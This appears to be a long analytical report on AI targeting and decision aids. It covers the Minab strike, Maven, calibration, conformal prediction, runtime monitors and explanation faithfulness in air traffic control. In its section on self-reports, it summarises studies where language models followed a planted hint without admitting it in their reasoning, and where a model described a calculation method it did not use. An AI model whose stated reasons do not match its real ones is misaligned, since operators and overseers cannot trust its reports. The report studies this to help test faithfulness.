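These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. All of them start from the same wrong entry, and AI did not invent the target or misread a picture in any of them. They differ over whether officers accepted the school as a target because it was on an old list or because Maven recommended it. Both could be true if Maven took its first-day recommendations from that list. Klare reports that senior officials said Maven helped identify top-priority targets in the campaign, so it was probably not used only for moving targets.

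If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff showed automation bias. Maven's recommendation added no evidence that the building was military, because the software had taken that classification from the database. An officer who found the school first in the DIA's records and then among Maven's recommendations might have mistaken these for two independent sources.

The strike could have happened without Maven, because people make such mistakes without it. They did in Belgrade, and Lawfare describes another case in Afghanistan in August 2021, when a strike on people whom the United States had misidentified killed ten civilians. But CSIS says that Maven made the first day's number of targets possible. With a tenth as many, the staff would have had more time for each and might not have reached the school that day. The military's logs could help to establish whether the strike depended on Maven,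 if they record when Maven first listed the school, who opened its entry and for how long.

Pentagon officials also stress that people make the decisions, and David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person made the final call at Minab. That was only his opinion, but Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human decision. The harder issue is whether that person could have known better. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a congressional hearing where Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, raised this issue. She said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" and that people who approve strikes often lack the information or the time to challenge a recommendation.

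Much of the story rests on anonymous sources. Satellite pictures show that the school had been separate from the base for about ten years, and the evidence for an American missile is strong and public. Several news organisations have reported the outdated database entry, each citing unnamed officials. The claims about bypassed alerts and about excessive trust in Maven each rest on a few anonymous sources, some of whom may want to protect their own agency. Presumably, intelligence staff would rather blame commanders for ignoring the alerts, while commanders would rather blame the data.

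The earliest accounts disagreed about what the target was meant to be. One person told the Washington Post, whose report The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, that the building was on file as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area but did not know whether officials had confused the two.

### What has changed in Maven

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. It also uses more public information about civilian activity near a target. CENTCOM has tightened its procedures for updating its records of planned targets before a strike.

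These changes suit the fault at Minab quite well. Software can find inconsistencies such as a business directory listing a school at an address that the DIA lists as a naval facility. But Maven cannot correct the DIA's database, so someone at the agency still has to change the entry. Until then, any other program that uses the database will get the old label.

There may also be nothing to flag if a school opened last month in a former barracks and has no website or painted playground. Public information can be wrong, and an enemy could plant a false listing to protect a real base.

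The more serious doubt is whether people will act on a flag. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had alerts about old intelligence in February and bypassed them. More alerts will not help much if commanders can still bypass them. It is unclear whether a flag in Maven now stops a strike from going ahead until someone has dealt with it. If a large part of the database is old, flags could also become so common that staff dismiss them by habit.

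### How many reviewers would it take?

Dealing with a flag takes time, and so does a routine check of a target that has none. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour. Assume that a reviewer needs 20 minutes to compare new pictures of a site with old ones, search public sources and write down the result. This figure is only an assumption, and a difficult site could take much longer. At that rate, each hour brings about 14 hours of checking:

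42 targets × 20 minutes = 840 minutes = 14 hours.

CENTCOM would therefore have needed 14 reviewers working without a pause, or 42 people in eight-hour shifts. Four reviewers on duty at a time would have had less than six minutes per target, and one person working all 24 hours would have had 86 seconds.

CENTCOM's specialists in civilian harm, whose job includes knowing where schools are, could not have done the checking alone. According to the letter from Congress, their number has reportedly fallen from more than ten to one, and Bloomberg reported that they did not assess the school before the strike. Other officers also review targets, so the shortage of specialists does not show how many people were checking that day.

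The time pressure at Minab came from the number of targets that commanders wanted to hit at once, not from any threat posed by the school or the base. Unlike a mobile launcher, the buildings would have been in the same place a week later.

There is a military case for hitting many targets on the same day, because ships can leave port and officers can go into hiding once the first bombs fall. But that does not require checking all the targets on the same day. A thousand checks of 20 minutes each take about 333 hours. Spread over the 30 days before the war, that is about 11 hours a day, or less than six hours each for two people.

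A check made a month early can itself go out of date, but if 1% of sites change their use each year, as in the earlier example, only about one in 1,000 would change in those 30 days. A final check of new images might catch that change. Early checking would also leave more time for doubtful cases, and for the verification that the law of war requires of commanders.

It cannot cover targets that an armed force finds only after the fighting has started. Democracy Now! (2026) reported the Trump administration's claim that American forces had struck 11,000 targets by the 32nd day of the war. That averages about 350 a day, and reviewing them at 20 minutes per target would keep five reviewers busy around the clock.

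## Can a system tell its user when it is likely to be wrong?

Reviewers who can't check every recommendation could start with the doubtful ones, if the software marked them. But some errors show no sign that software could detect. The old entry for the school in Minab looked like any other entry in the database, so a confidence score computed from it would not have been low. Other errors are more predictable, because they occur when a model is used in conditions missing from its training data.

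### Why models fail in new conditions

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels on the training examples. It does not establish how the model will handle an input unlike any of those examples. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use. New terrain, fog, a different sensor, jamming or enemy decoys can cause it.

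Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish changes in how a scene looks, such as different weather or lighting, from changes in what it contains, such as a new type of vehicle. Either can be severe. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, trained a detector on clear-weather drone pictures of a simulated city. In clear weather, 75% of its detections were right and it found 62% of the objects. On the hardest of three mixed-weather test sets, those figures fell to 16% and 14%. Detectors trained on snow, dust, rain or fog did better on that set, with 40% to 46% of their detections right, but they still found only about a quarter of the objects.

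A change of sensor can do similar damage while overall accuracy still looks acceptable. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise ships in radar pictures from one satellite and tested them on much sharper pictures from another. One model was right 64% of the time, but about 64% of the test ships were cargo ships and it labelled almost every ship as cargo. It missed every tanker and fishing vessel. Much research on recognising military vehicles by radar has a related weakness. According to *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), most of the algorithms rely on a 1990s dataset collected under ideal conditions, so good results on it cannot show that the problem is solved.

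Most classifiers also have no way to answer "none of these". The last step turns the model's raw scores, *a*, into shares that always add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*a*ₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ).

A classifier whose only labels are "launcher", "truck" and "bus" will divide 100% of the probability among those three even when the picture shows an inflatable decoy, and it may assign nearly all of it to one label.

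### Calibration

Users can treat a model's confidence score as a probability only if the model is calibrated, which means, for example, that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. To measure calibration, testers group the model's answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

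Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The models were overconfident on average, but not everywhere:

| Task | Average stated confidence | Actual chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| All question sets | 88% | 79% |
| Guess a person's age at death to within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Guess it to within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

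In the guessing task, the models were given only a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. Confidence fell as the task got harder, but by much less than the chance of being right, so overconfidence was worst on the hardest version. These results are averages across models that differed greatly. Across all versions of the task, the five "reasoning" models had a stated confidence of 53.5% and a 54.2% chance of being right, while the other six had a stated confidence of 66.5% and a 52.8% chance.

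Newer models can do this well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. It used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses among four options and says 25% each time will score about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser would. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it got 55% of the questions right. It would have scored about 0.25 by saying "55%" every time.

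A good result for one model is weak evidence about a cheaper one, even when both come from the same company and generation, as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite do. That matters to armed forces that swap models in and out of Maven. The test included no model from xAI, and its questions did not resemble battle planning. Very small models seem to be a poor choice if the user needs to know when to doubt them. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong, which is a problem for offline assistants that have to run on a laptop.

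Calibration alone isn't enough to show users which answers are likely to be wrong. A model that is right 79% of the time and assigns 79% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the scores don't help users decide which answers to check.

Engineers can correct a model's confidence after training. If its "90%" answers are right only 80% of the time, the software can display 80%. But the correction is based on past data and can fail when new inputs differ from that data. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested programs that locate objects in three dimensions. Corrupted inputs made the usual corrections almost useless, although a version that adjusted for each input's unfamiliarity held up better. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) compared detectors on ordinary photographs and on pictures of tattoos. On the tattoos, one detector's performance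 fell by 69% while its measured uncertainty barely rose. Another's performance fell by 76%, but its uncertainty nearly doubled, so its user would have had a warning.

### When poor data make a risk look small

Satellite operators have a different problem with probabilities, and it needs no machine learning. Their software estimates how closely two objects will pass and how large the tracking error is, and computes the chance of a collision. If the objects are small compared with the tracking error, this is approximately

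*P* ≈ (*R*² ÷ 2*S*²) × exp(−*D*² ÷ 2*S*²),

where *R* is the combined radius of the objects, *D* the estimated miss distance and *S* the tracking error (one standard deviation, the same in each direction). Take a combined radius of 10 metres and an estimated miss of 1 kilometre:

| Tracking error | Computed chance of collision |
|---|---|
| 200 m | about 1 in 200 million |
| 700 m | about 1 in 27,000 |
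| 10 km | about 1 in 2 million |

The calculated risk rises and then falls as the data get worse. When the error is very large, the calculation spreads the probability over so wide an area that little of it lands on the small region where the objects would collide. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that this effect, called probability dilution, leads operators to underestimate their risk severely and persistently. Tok, Yağlıoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Early Prediction of Satellite Collision Probability Using a Hybrid TCN-Transformer Model*, generally treat a probability below one in a million as not risky. Under that rule, the operator in the last row would take no action despite hardly knowing where the objects are.

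Balch and his co-authors would instead draw a region of uncertainty around each object and move the satellite if the regions overlap, which caps the collision risk at a level the operator chooses. Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, also find that the usual estimate can be badly biased and prefer to work with the miss distance. However, the low figure is arguably a fair summary of what the operator knows, since most such passes do miss. Regions 10 kilometres wide would overlap constantly, and an operator who dodged every time would waste a lot of fuel. Whichever rule an operator follows, the screen should show the tracking error next to the probability, because "one in 2 million" can mean either that the objects will miss or that their positions are poorly known.

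Waiting for better tracking data helps, but it leaves less time for a manoeuvre, especially for satellites with weak electric thrusters. Tok and colleagues therefore trained a model to forecast the risk estimate in the next update. A team could use the forecast to start planning a manoeuvre before the update arrives, but it would also need to know how often the model classifies a dangerous pass as safe.

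### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. It works with any trained model. The engineer needs a tolerated error rate, α, and some calibration cases, which are examples with known answers that the model did not train on.

Suppose there are 99 calibration pictures of vehicles and α is 0.1. For each picture, the engineer computes a score of 1 minus the share the model gave to the true label, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The engineer then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks number ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = 100 × 0.9 = 90. Say this score is 0.8. For each new picture, the software lists every label whose score would be 0.8 or less, which means a share of at least 20%. If the model gives one 55% for launcher, 30% for truck and 15% for bus, the set is {launcher,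 truck}.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new picture is the same sort of case as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th calibration score, in which case the true label is in the set. In general,

P(true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

This is true even of a bad model, which simply produces larger sets.

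Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied conformal prediction to a camera system for landing, in a project involving Airbus. The software draws a box round the runway, and later steps need the whole runway inside it to work out the aircraft's position. Ordinary detectors' boxes overlapped the runway very well but usually cut off a bit of it. The researchers used calibration cases to work out how far to move each side outward. They allowed a total error rate (α) of 30%, split equally among the four sides at 7.5% each. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74% to 77% of cases, against a target of 70%, and the sides had moved by only 7 to 12 pixels on average.

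Seventy percent is far too low for a landing aid. A smaller α gives bigger boxes, which make the later steps less precise, and it also needs more data. The ranking has a usable place only if the number of calibration cases, *n*, is at least 1/α − 1, so a guarantee of no more than one error in a million would take at least 999,999 cases.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If launchers make up 5% of the vehicles, a system could leave the right label out of the set for every launcher, include it for 95% of the other vehicles, and still include it in just over 90% of cases. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the probability applies to the procedure and not to any one prediction. Someone who sees {launcher, truck} can't conclude that this vehicle has a 90% chance of being one or the other.

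Most importantly, the counting argument fails if the new case differs in kind from the calibration cases. Fog can cause such a difference, and an enemy will create one deliberately. An opponent who learns which vehicles the model gets wrong can field more of them, and the 90% then applies to a mix of vehicles that no longer exists. A decoy that the model scores as 97% launcher produces a set with one label, which looks like certainty. Variants of the method can keep the guarantee when someone tampers with the input, but designers have to assume a limit on the tampering, which the enemy may exceed. Fresh calibration cases from the battlefield would help for a while, but someone would have to establish what each of those 99 objects really was, and the enemy could then change the decoys.

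### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to test whether an input resembles the training data before trusting the answer. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. The simplest detectors measure properties of the picture. Dario and colleagues recorded the brightness, saturation, edges and amount of variation in their training images, and rejected any new image with an extreme value on one of the four. Others work inside the model, which turns each picture into a long list of numbers. The detector averages those lists for each known class and scores a new picture by its distance from the nearest average:

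*s*(*x*) = min over classes *c* of ‖*z*(*x*) − μ_c‖.

A large distance suggests something new.

Awais and colleagues tested this by leaving one type of ship out of the training data and checking which scores could detect it. Their measure amounts to the chance that an unfamiliar ship gets a higher score than a familiar one, so 50% is no better than chance. With tankers left out, distance reached 88% on the sharper satellite pictures and the model's own confidence only 43%, so the model tended to be surer about tankers, which it had never seen, than about ships it knew. On the coarser pictures, distance reached only 48% for tankers. A third technique, which runs the model ten times with random parts switched off and checks whether the answers vary, stayed near 50% throughout. These are the best results among six models, and someone choosing a model before the unknown ships appeared would probably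 do worse.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from detecting wrong answers. When Dario and colleagues added slight noise to pictures of runways, the model was wrong on 32% of them, and the picture-based detector rejected 99.8%. It caught every error, but it also rejected nearly all the correct answers. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the model was wrong on 39% of the pictures and the detector missed about 85% of those errors, presumably because that blur hardly changes brightness or the other three measures. No detector of this type will catch errors on pictures that look normal, including those an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice.

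### Declining to answer

A system that detects its own likely errors can abstain, or give no answer, in doubtful cases. The designer sets the threshold, and a stricter one lets fewer errors through but leaves more cases unanswered. Dario and colleagues measured this trade-off for three monitors on 2,212 synthetic runway images without added corruption. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft was within the operational design domain, the conditions engineers had designed the system for (here a range of positions and angles on approach). The second was the picture-based detector, and the third checked for unusual values inside the model itself.

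| | Images answered | Wrong answers, as a share of all images | Wrong answers, as a share of answered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Internal monitor only | 89.4% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| All three monitors | 59.2% | 10.5% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together halved the number of errors, but they also rejected correct answers for 31% of all images. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how often the accepted answers were wrong, which is what matters to a pilot who sees an answer on the screen. The monitors lowered this rate only slightly from 20.2%, where rejecting images at random would have left it. Most of the improvement came from the internal monitor. The other two rejected another 30% of the images and made the remaining answers barely more reliable.

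The study used a small model, a deliberately simple picture-based detector and a strict standard for a correct box, so a serious product should do better. A camera also takes many pictures during an approach, so a system could fill some of the gaps left by rejected ones. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too much for safety-critical use.

Abstention worked much better in the drone test. Ngu and colleagues had software learn rules that flag likely mistakes, such as a pedestrian overlapping a vehicle, and discarded the flagged detections. On the hardest weather set, this raised the share of the clear-weather model's detections that were correct from 16% to 54%, while the share of objects it found fell only from 14% to 13%. This helps anyone who has to check the detections, but the model still missed 87% of the objects, and filtering can't recover them. The rules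 did little or nothing for the models trained on bad weather.

Picking out a system's doubtful answers stops being worthwhile when too many of its answers are wrong. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of software that outlines objects in images, found that when images differed greatly from the training data, most of the output was wrong, so setting aside the least certain parts removed few of the errors. It recommends flagging whole images in such cases.

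Checking for physical consistency relies less on a model's own confidence estimate. Satellite-navigation receivers compare signals from more satellites than they need, so they can detect a faulty signal that doesn't match the rest. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts this idea to points that a model locates on a runway. The check should work well against a single bad point, but less well if fog or deliberate deception shifts all the points together.

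### What a user can do in ten seconds

Suppose that a launcher will be out of reach in ten seconds and the screen says "launcher, 85%". Even if that figure is perfectly calibrated, it doesn't say whether to act. That depends on the stakes. If acting wrongly does harm *H* and acting rightly does good *B*, acting is worthwhile only when *p* is greater than *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*). If the harm is nine times the good, the threshold is 90% and the answer is no. Hardly anyone can weigh that in ten seconds, so a commander would have to set the threshold beforehand. The user then only compares two numbers, which the software could do as well, and the real decision about risk took place when the commander chose the threshold. The user can still add something the model lacks, such as a radio report that buses are evacuating the area. (How people actually respond to stated confidence is a separate matter.)

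A set of options is more useful if all of them call for the same action. If a crew with a sick passenger gets three possible airports, all to the north, they can turn north now and choose later. The set {launcher, bus} is less useful because its two labels call for opposite actions. The user at least knows what to check, but if there is no time for a second look, the only safe choice is not to fire.

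Silence is the hardest output to interpret, because an empty screen may mean that there is no danger, that the system has failed, or that it has abstained. A user with ten seconds to act can't find out which. A system that abstains therefore needs a distinct signal to show that it has done so, and a person or another system must be ready to take over. A person may struggle to do this, since fog that makes a camera system abstain can also obscure the pilot's view.

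The warning also has to arrive in time. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that engineers should judge shift detectors by their delay as well as their accuracy. If a detector needs 100 images to notice that conditions have changed, and the camera takes ten a second, a user with ten seconds to decide will have no time left once the images are collected.

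## What should an explanation contain, and does it describe what the system really did?

A user can learn from a well-calibrated confidence score how often to expect errors, but not what might be wrong with the current recommendation. To find that out, the user needs an explanation that gives reasons. Some reasons help the user check the recommendation and others describe how the software arrived at it, and an explanation can do one of these well but fail at the other.

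### Who needs an explanation, and for what

A developer whose program keeps sending heat-seeking weapons against targets under cloud needs to find the fault, and may have weeks to do it. An accident investigator needs to know what data the program received, what it displayed and what the user did next. An operator only needs to know whether to follow one recommendation before it expires.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, bases its guidance on this difference. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning separates explainability for engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators from "operational" explainability for the pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers who use a system. Engineers should be able to look for hidden bias and unintended behaviour. For investigators, the manufacturer should provide recordings detailed enough to reconstruct the order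 of inputs and outputs, kept in crashworthy memory if the system flies. Investigators can use these recordings to work out what happened, although the recordings are not explanations in themselves.

Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, asked eight licensed air traffic controllers about an imaginary AI that detects a conflict between aircraft and proposes a solution. Seven did not want an explanation when the advice matched their own plan. All eight wanted one for writing a report afterwards, which was the clearest demand, and seven wanted one for talking to a supervisor. Yet they ranked these two purposes as the least important of 11, and safety as the most important, though the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. These eight people were imagining the tool, and may not know what they would want from a real one.

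### One conflict, explained six ways

In an invented example, two airliners are cruising at the same height and at 480 knots, one eastbound and one northbound. In about eight minutes they will pass 3 nautical miles apart, but the rules require them to be separated by 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. A tool recommends that the northbound flight turn left by five degrees, which would widen the gap to about 7 nautical miles.

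Feature attribution scores each input by its influence on the output. A common method is to change one input slightly and measure how much the output changes. Here, each degree of left turn adds about 0.8 miles to the gap, and slowing the northbound flight by one knot adds about 0.1 miles. Heading therefore looks eight times as important as speed, but only because the method compares one degree with one knot.

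Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, used this method on a program they had trained to steer one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. They calculated

saliency = ∂*Q*max ÷ ∂*s*,

where *s* is an input and *Q*max is the program's estimate of the reward it will collect if it takes its best action. Near the zone, the zone's coordinates had the most influence, which looks reassuring. But the formula shows what affects the program's estimate of how well things will go. Why it turned left and not right depends on the difference between its estimates for the two turns, which the chart leaves out. The zone also seems to have stayed in one place throughout training, so the program had no chance to learn what different coordinates would mean. Mehmeti and colleagues did not test the charts on controllers.

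An attribution can be accurate and still not help the person using it. In the European research project ARTIMATION, air traffic controllers saw charts of the factors behind predicted take-off delays, made with three different attribution methods. Fennedy and colleagues report that the controllers criticised all three because the charts did not show why the factors mattered operationally.

A tool can instead show similar past cases. For example, it might show that in 17 of 20 similar conflicts, the controller turned the aircraft that would reach the crossing second. An experienced controller can judge such evidence easily, but its value depends on what counts as similar. A thunderstorm to the left of today's flight may make all 20 cases irrelevant. Software can also make its recommendation another way and look up matching cases afterwards. Those cases support the advice but do not show how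 the software arrived at it.

A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to different advice. For example, if the northbound flight were doing 450 knots, the two aircraft would pass 6 miles apart and no turn would be necessary. This explanation is precise and easy to check, but it also seems to offer slowing the aircraft as a second solution, which many controllers wouldn't use. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, cites an older study of controllers in seven countries that lists "never use speed as a resolution mechanism" among the profession's taboos. Fennedy and colleagues point out that people usually want to know why the system rejected the alternative they had in mind, so a good counterfactual has to start from the controller's plan.

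A provenance record would list the radar positions as four seconds old, the route as filed this morning and the wind forecast as three hours old, so the controller could see which input to doubt. At Minab, the date when someone last confirmed the building's use would have been more helpful than any account of how Maven ranked it, although officers reportedly bypassed alerts with much the same content. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Brazil's armed forces measure the share of recommendations that arrive with a complete chain of evidence back to their sources. That would be easy to count, but it would treat a recommendation as a success even if its complete chain led to a wrong database entry.

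The tool can also list the constraints that ruled out other plans. For example, a climb would bring the northbound flight too close to a third aircraft above, and a five-degree right turn would shrink the gap to about 1 mile. In an optimiser, these reasons come directly from the calculation, and an engineer can confirm that a constraint mattered by removing it and running the optimiser again. A reader can also notice what is missing from the list. A battle manager in the Air Force's tests who saw "range, fuel, weapon type" might well have asked about cloud.

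A language model could put most of this into ordinary English, such as "Turn left to pass well behind the eastbound flight, because traffic above prevents a climb." This version is the easiest to read, but its connection to the recommendation is the hardest to establish.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The basic test is to change the factor that an explanation cites and see whether the output changes. If the explanation cites the eastbound flight as the reason for the turn, an engineer can delete that flight from the input and run the tool again. If the tool still recommends the turn, something else produced the recommendation. Perhaps controllers in the training data nearly always turned flights at that point on the route, and the model learned that pattern rather than the reason for it. Engineers should also change factors that the explanation leaves out, such as the airline's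 name, and confirm that the advice stays the same.

An explanation can fail a test and still be faithful. If two aircraft each block a climb, deleting only one leaves the climb ruled out, even though an explanation that names both is true. An edited input may also be impossible, such as an aircraft whose listed speed doesn't match its movement on the radar, and the model's response to it may show little about how it handles normal traffic.

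Language models add a further complication, since many of them can give different answers to the same question. The engineer then has to run each version many times and subtract the changes that happen anyway:

effect = share of answers that change when the factor changes − share that change when nothing does.

If 22% of the answers change after the cited factor is edited and 20% change without the edit, the factor had an effect of two percentage points, and an explanation based on it describes little of what the system did.

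Expert approval is a weaker test of whether an explanation is faithful. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) sets out how to show that a simulation of UK airspace is fit for its purpose. One of its claims is that the AI agents controlling the simulated traffic can explain their plans with enough accuracy and fidelity. The proposed evidence that those explanations are valid is people's assessments of how well the agents plan. Experienced controllers can judge whether a plan is sensible, but to judge whether it is faithful, they would have to compare the displayed plan with the instructions the agent then issues. If the two diverge while the traffic develops as expected, the agent was not using the displayed plan.

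### Can a language model report its own reasons?

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the change-one-factor test to written reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Both models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still sound, and a headquarters could use it. Testers could add a line to a planning file saying that the general likes the northern route, then check whether the model switches to that route and gives tactical reasons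 for it without mentioning the general.

Other research from the company compared a model's account with its internal activity. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. That method does give the correct answer, but the model had not used it.

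However, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which collects the company's interpretability research, lists an October 2025 study that found evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. The same page also states that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Models' self-reports may therefore contain real information, but a user can't yet tell which ones do.

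Interpretability researchers try to find out what a system really did by examining the network directly. Anthropic lists an October 2025 study that found geometric structure in how a model performs a counting task, but recommending a strike is a far more complex task.

This means no one can yet give an armed force a trustworthy record of why a large language model recommended a strike. Inspecting a model's internals also requires access to its files. The Pentagon could itself inspect the open-weight models it uses, but it would depend on the vendor for the others. Any explanation drawn from a model's internals needs the same tests as other explanations.

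Written reasons are still useful as a list of claims to check. If the stated reason for not climbing is traffic above, the controller can check the radar, and it hardly matters whether that traffic actually led to the model's recommendation. Whether the stated reason is the real one matters a great deal when the user can't check the claim, such as a claim that a building's pattern of visitors looks military.

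### What EASA asks of an explanation

EASA's objectives for operational users apply to tools like the diversion planner in the earlier Northfield example, since EASA's own examples include a cognitive assistant that proposes the best diversion. Explanations should be in a "clear and unambiguous form". They should also be relevant, which for EASA means that the person receiving the explanation can use it to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. An explanation can include the goal behind the advice, the steps and weights in the reasoning, the circumstances the system took into account, any trade-off between safety and cost, and the sources of the data. Two pilots, for instance, should know whether they are looking at the same weather source.

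The right level of detail depends on the user's expertise, the urgency of the situation and the user's trust in the system. A novice may need more than an expert, and nobody can absorb a long explanation in an emergency. EASA also observes that people who trust a system may accept fewer details. That is probably true, but designers should be careful about acting on it, because a display that adjusted to the user's trust would give the least information to the people most prone to automation bias.

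EASA sets out different times for explaining a system to its users. Training before the flight gives them what EASA calls "latent" explainability, because a pilot who knows how a system works can often infer the reasons for its behaviour. Information that affects the conduct of a flight should come before the system acts, and users should be able to ask for more detail when they need it. In a time-critical situation, however, EASA sees no need for a real-time explanation and no benefit from one, and the explanation can come afterwards.

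Under EASA's one-sentence objective on validity, the manufacturer should "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" for each output that matters to the task. EASA suggests ways to meet its objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but not this one, and it does not state whether a valid explanation has to be faithful. One company might try to comply by having a panel of pilots approve the explanations. Another might have engineers alter the cited factors in a thousand runs, which, unlike the pilots' approval, would test whether the explanations describe what the system did.

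Issue 02 is guidance, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed. EASA has since published a proposed Issue 03, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026. It adds techniques such as reinforcement learning and covers systems that work while the human is at a distance or absent (EASA, 2026). Separately, EASA's notice NPA 2025-07 proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability as part of that framework and says a second notice is expected to connect the framework to existing aviation rules.

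### What controllers did with explanations

From 2017 to 2021, research teams in the Explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed explanation methods and tested them on users. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reviewed the results in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (2021) and reported that users preferred systems that gave explanations. But explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse.

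Air traffic controllers have been harder to satisfy. In the ARTIMATION project, Hurter and colleagues tested three ways of displaying solutions to traffic conflicts with 11 experienced controllers, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. The simplest display, the "black box", showed the new routes, the smallest distance between the aircraft, and the orders to give. A heat map added green areas for safe routes and red ones for conflicts. A storyboard added a timeline, a less efficient alternative, and the latest solution that would still work if the controller waited. In each trial, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for 30 to 60 seconds, and then drew the solution they would choose.

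All 11 experienced controllers preferred the black box, and so did six of the students. They found it more straightforward and quicker to use, and some complained that the heat map covered information on the radar. Participants overall also rated the black box's advice easier to understand than the storyboard's. Recordings of the experienced controllers' brain activity favoured the storyboard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

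The name "black box" doesn't fit that display well, because it already showed where every aircraft would go and how close they would come to each other, which is most of what a controller needs to check the plan. The controllers turned down extra information about the alternatives the algorithm had explored. They also rated the displays after short trials with one conflict at a time, and ratings don't show which display would lead to the safest decisions.

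The MAHALO project tested explanation together with personalisation. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports a study of 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden, with data from 32 of them analysed. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand so that the researchers could learn their habits. Weeks later, they received advice that matched their own habits, their group's habits, or the output of an optimiser that ignored both. The advice was a line showing the new heading, presented either alone, with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, or with both the diagram and a written explanation. Every controller saw all nine combinations in each of two traffic situations, for a total of 18 runs.

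More explanation had no significant overall effect on any of the measures, which included acceptance, understanding, workload and response time. If anything, responses became slightly less favourable, probably because the fuller displays showed how far apart the system would keep the aircraft. Controllers who would have chosen a similar distance generally liked the optimiser's advice as much or more when they saw the details, while those with different preferences tended to like it less. In one situation with the fullest display, the median change to the distance was zero in the first group and 2.6 miles in the second. These groups had only seven to nine people each, and the researchers made many comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

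If that reading is right, acceptance fell because the explanations worked and showed people that they disagreed with the system. Westin and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for understanding, which may not increase agreement. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, another paper from the project, uses the term "peculiar AI" for a system that does strange things for reasons its user understands. A controller can sensibly overrule such a system. But MAHALO varied how well the advice suited a controller's preferences, not whether the advice was safe, so it can't show whether explanations help people catch a dangerous recommendation.

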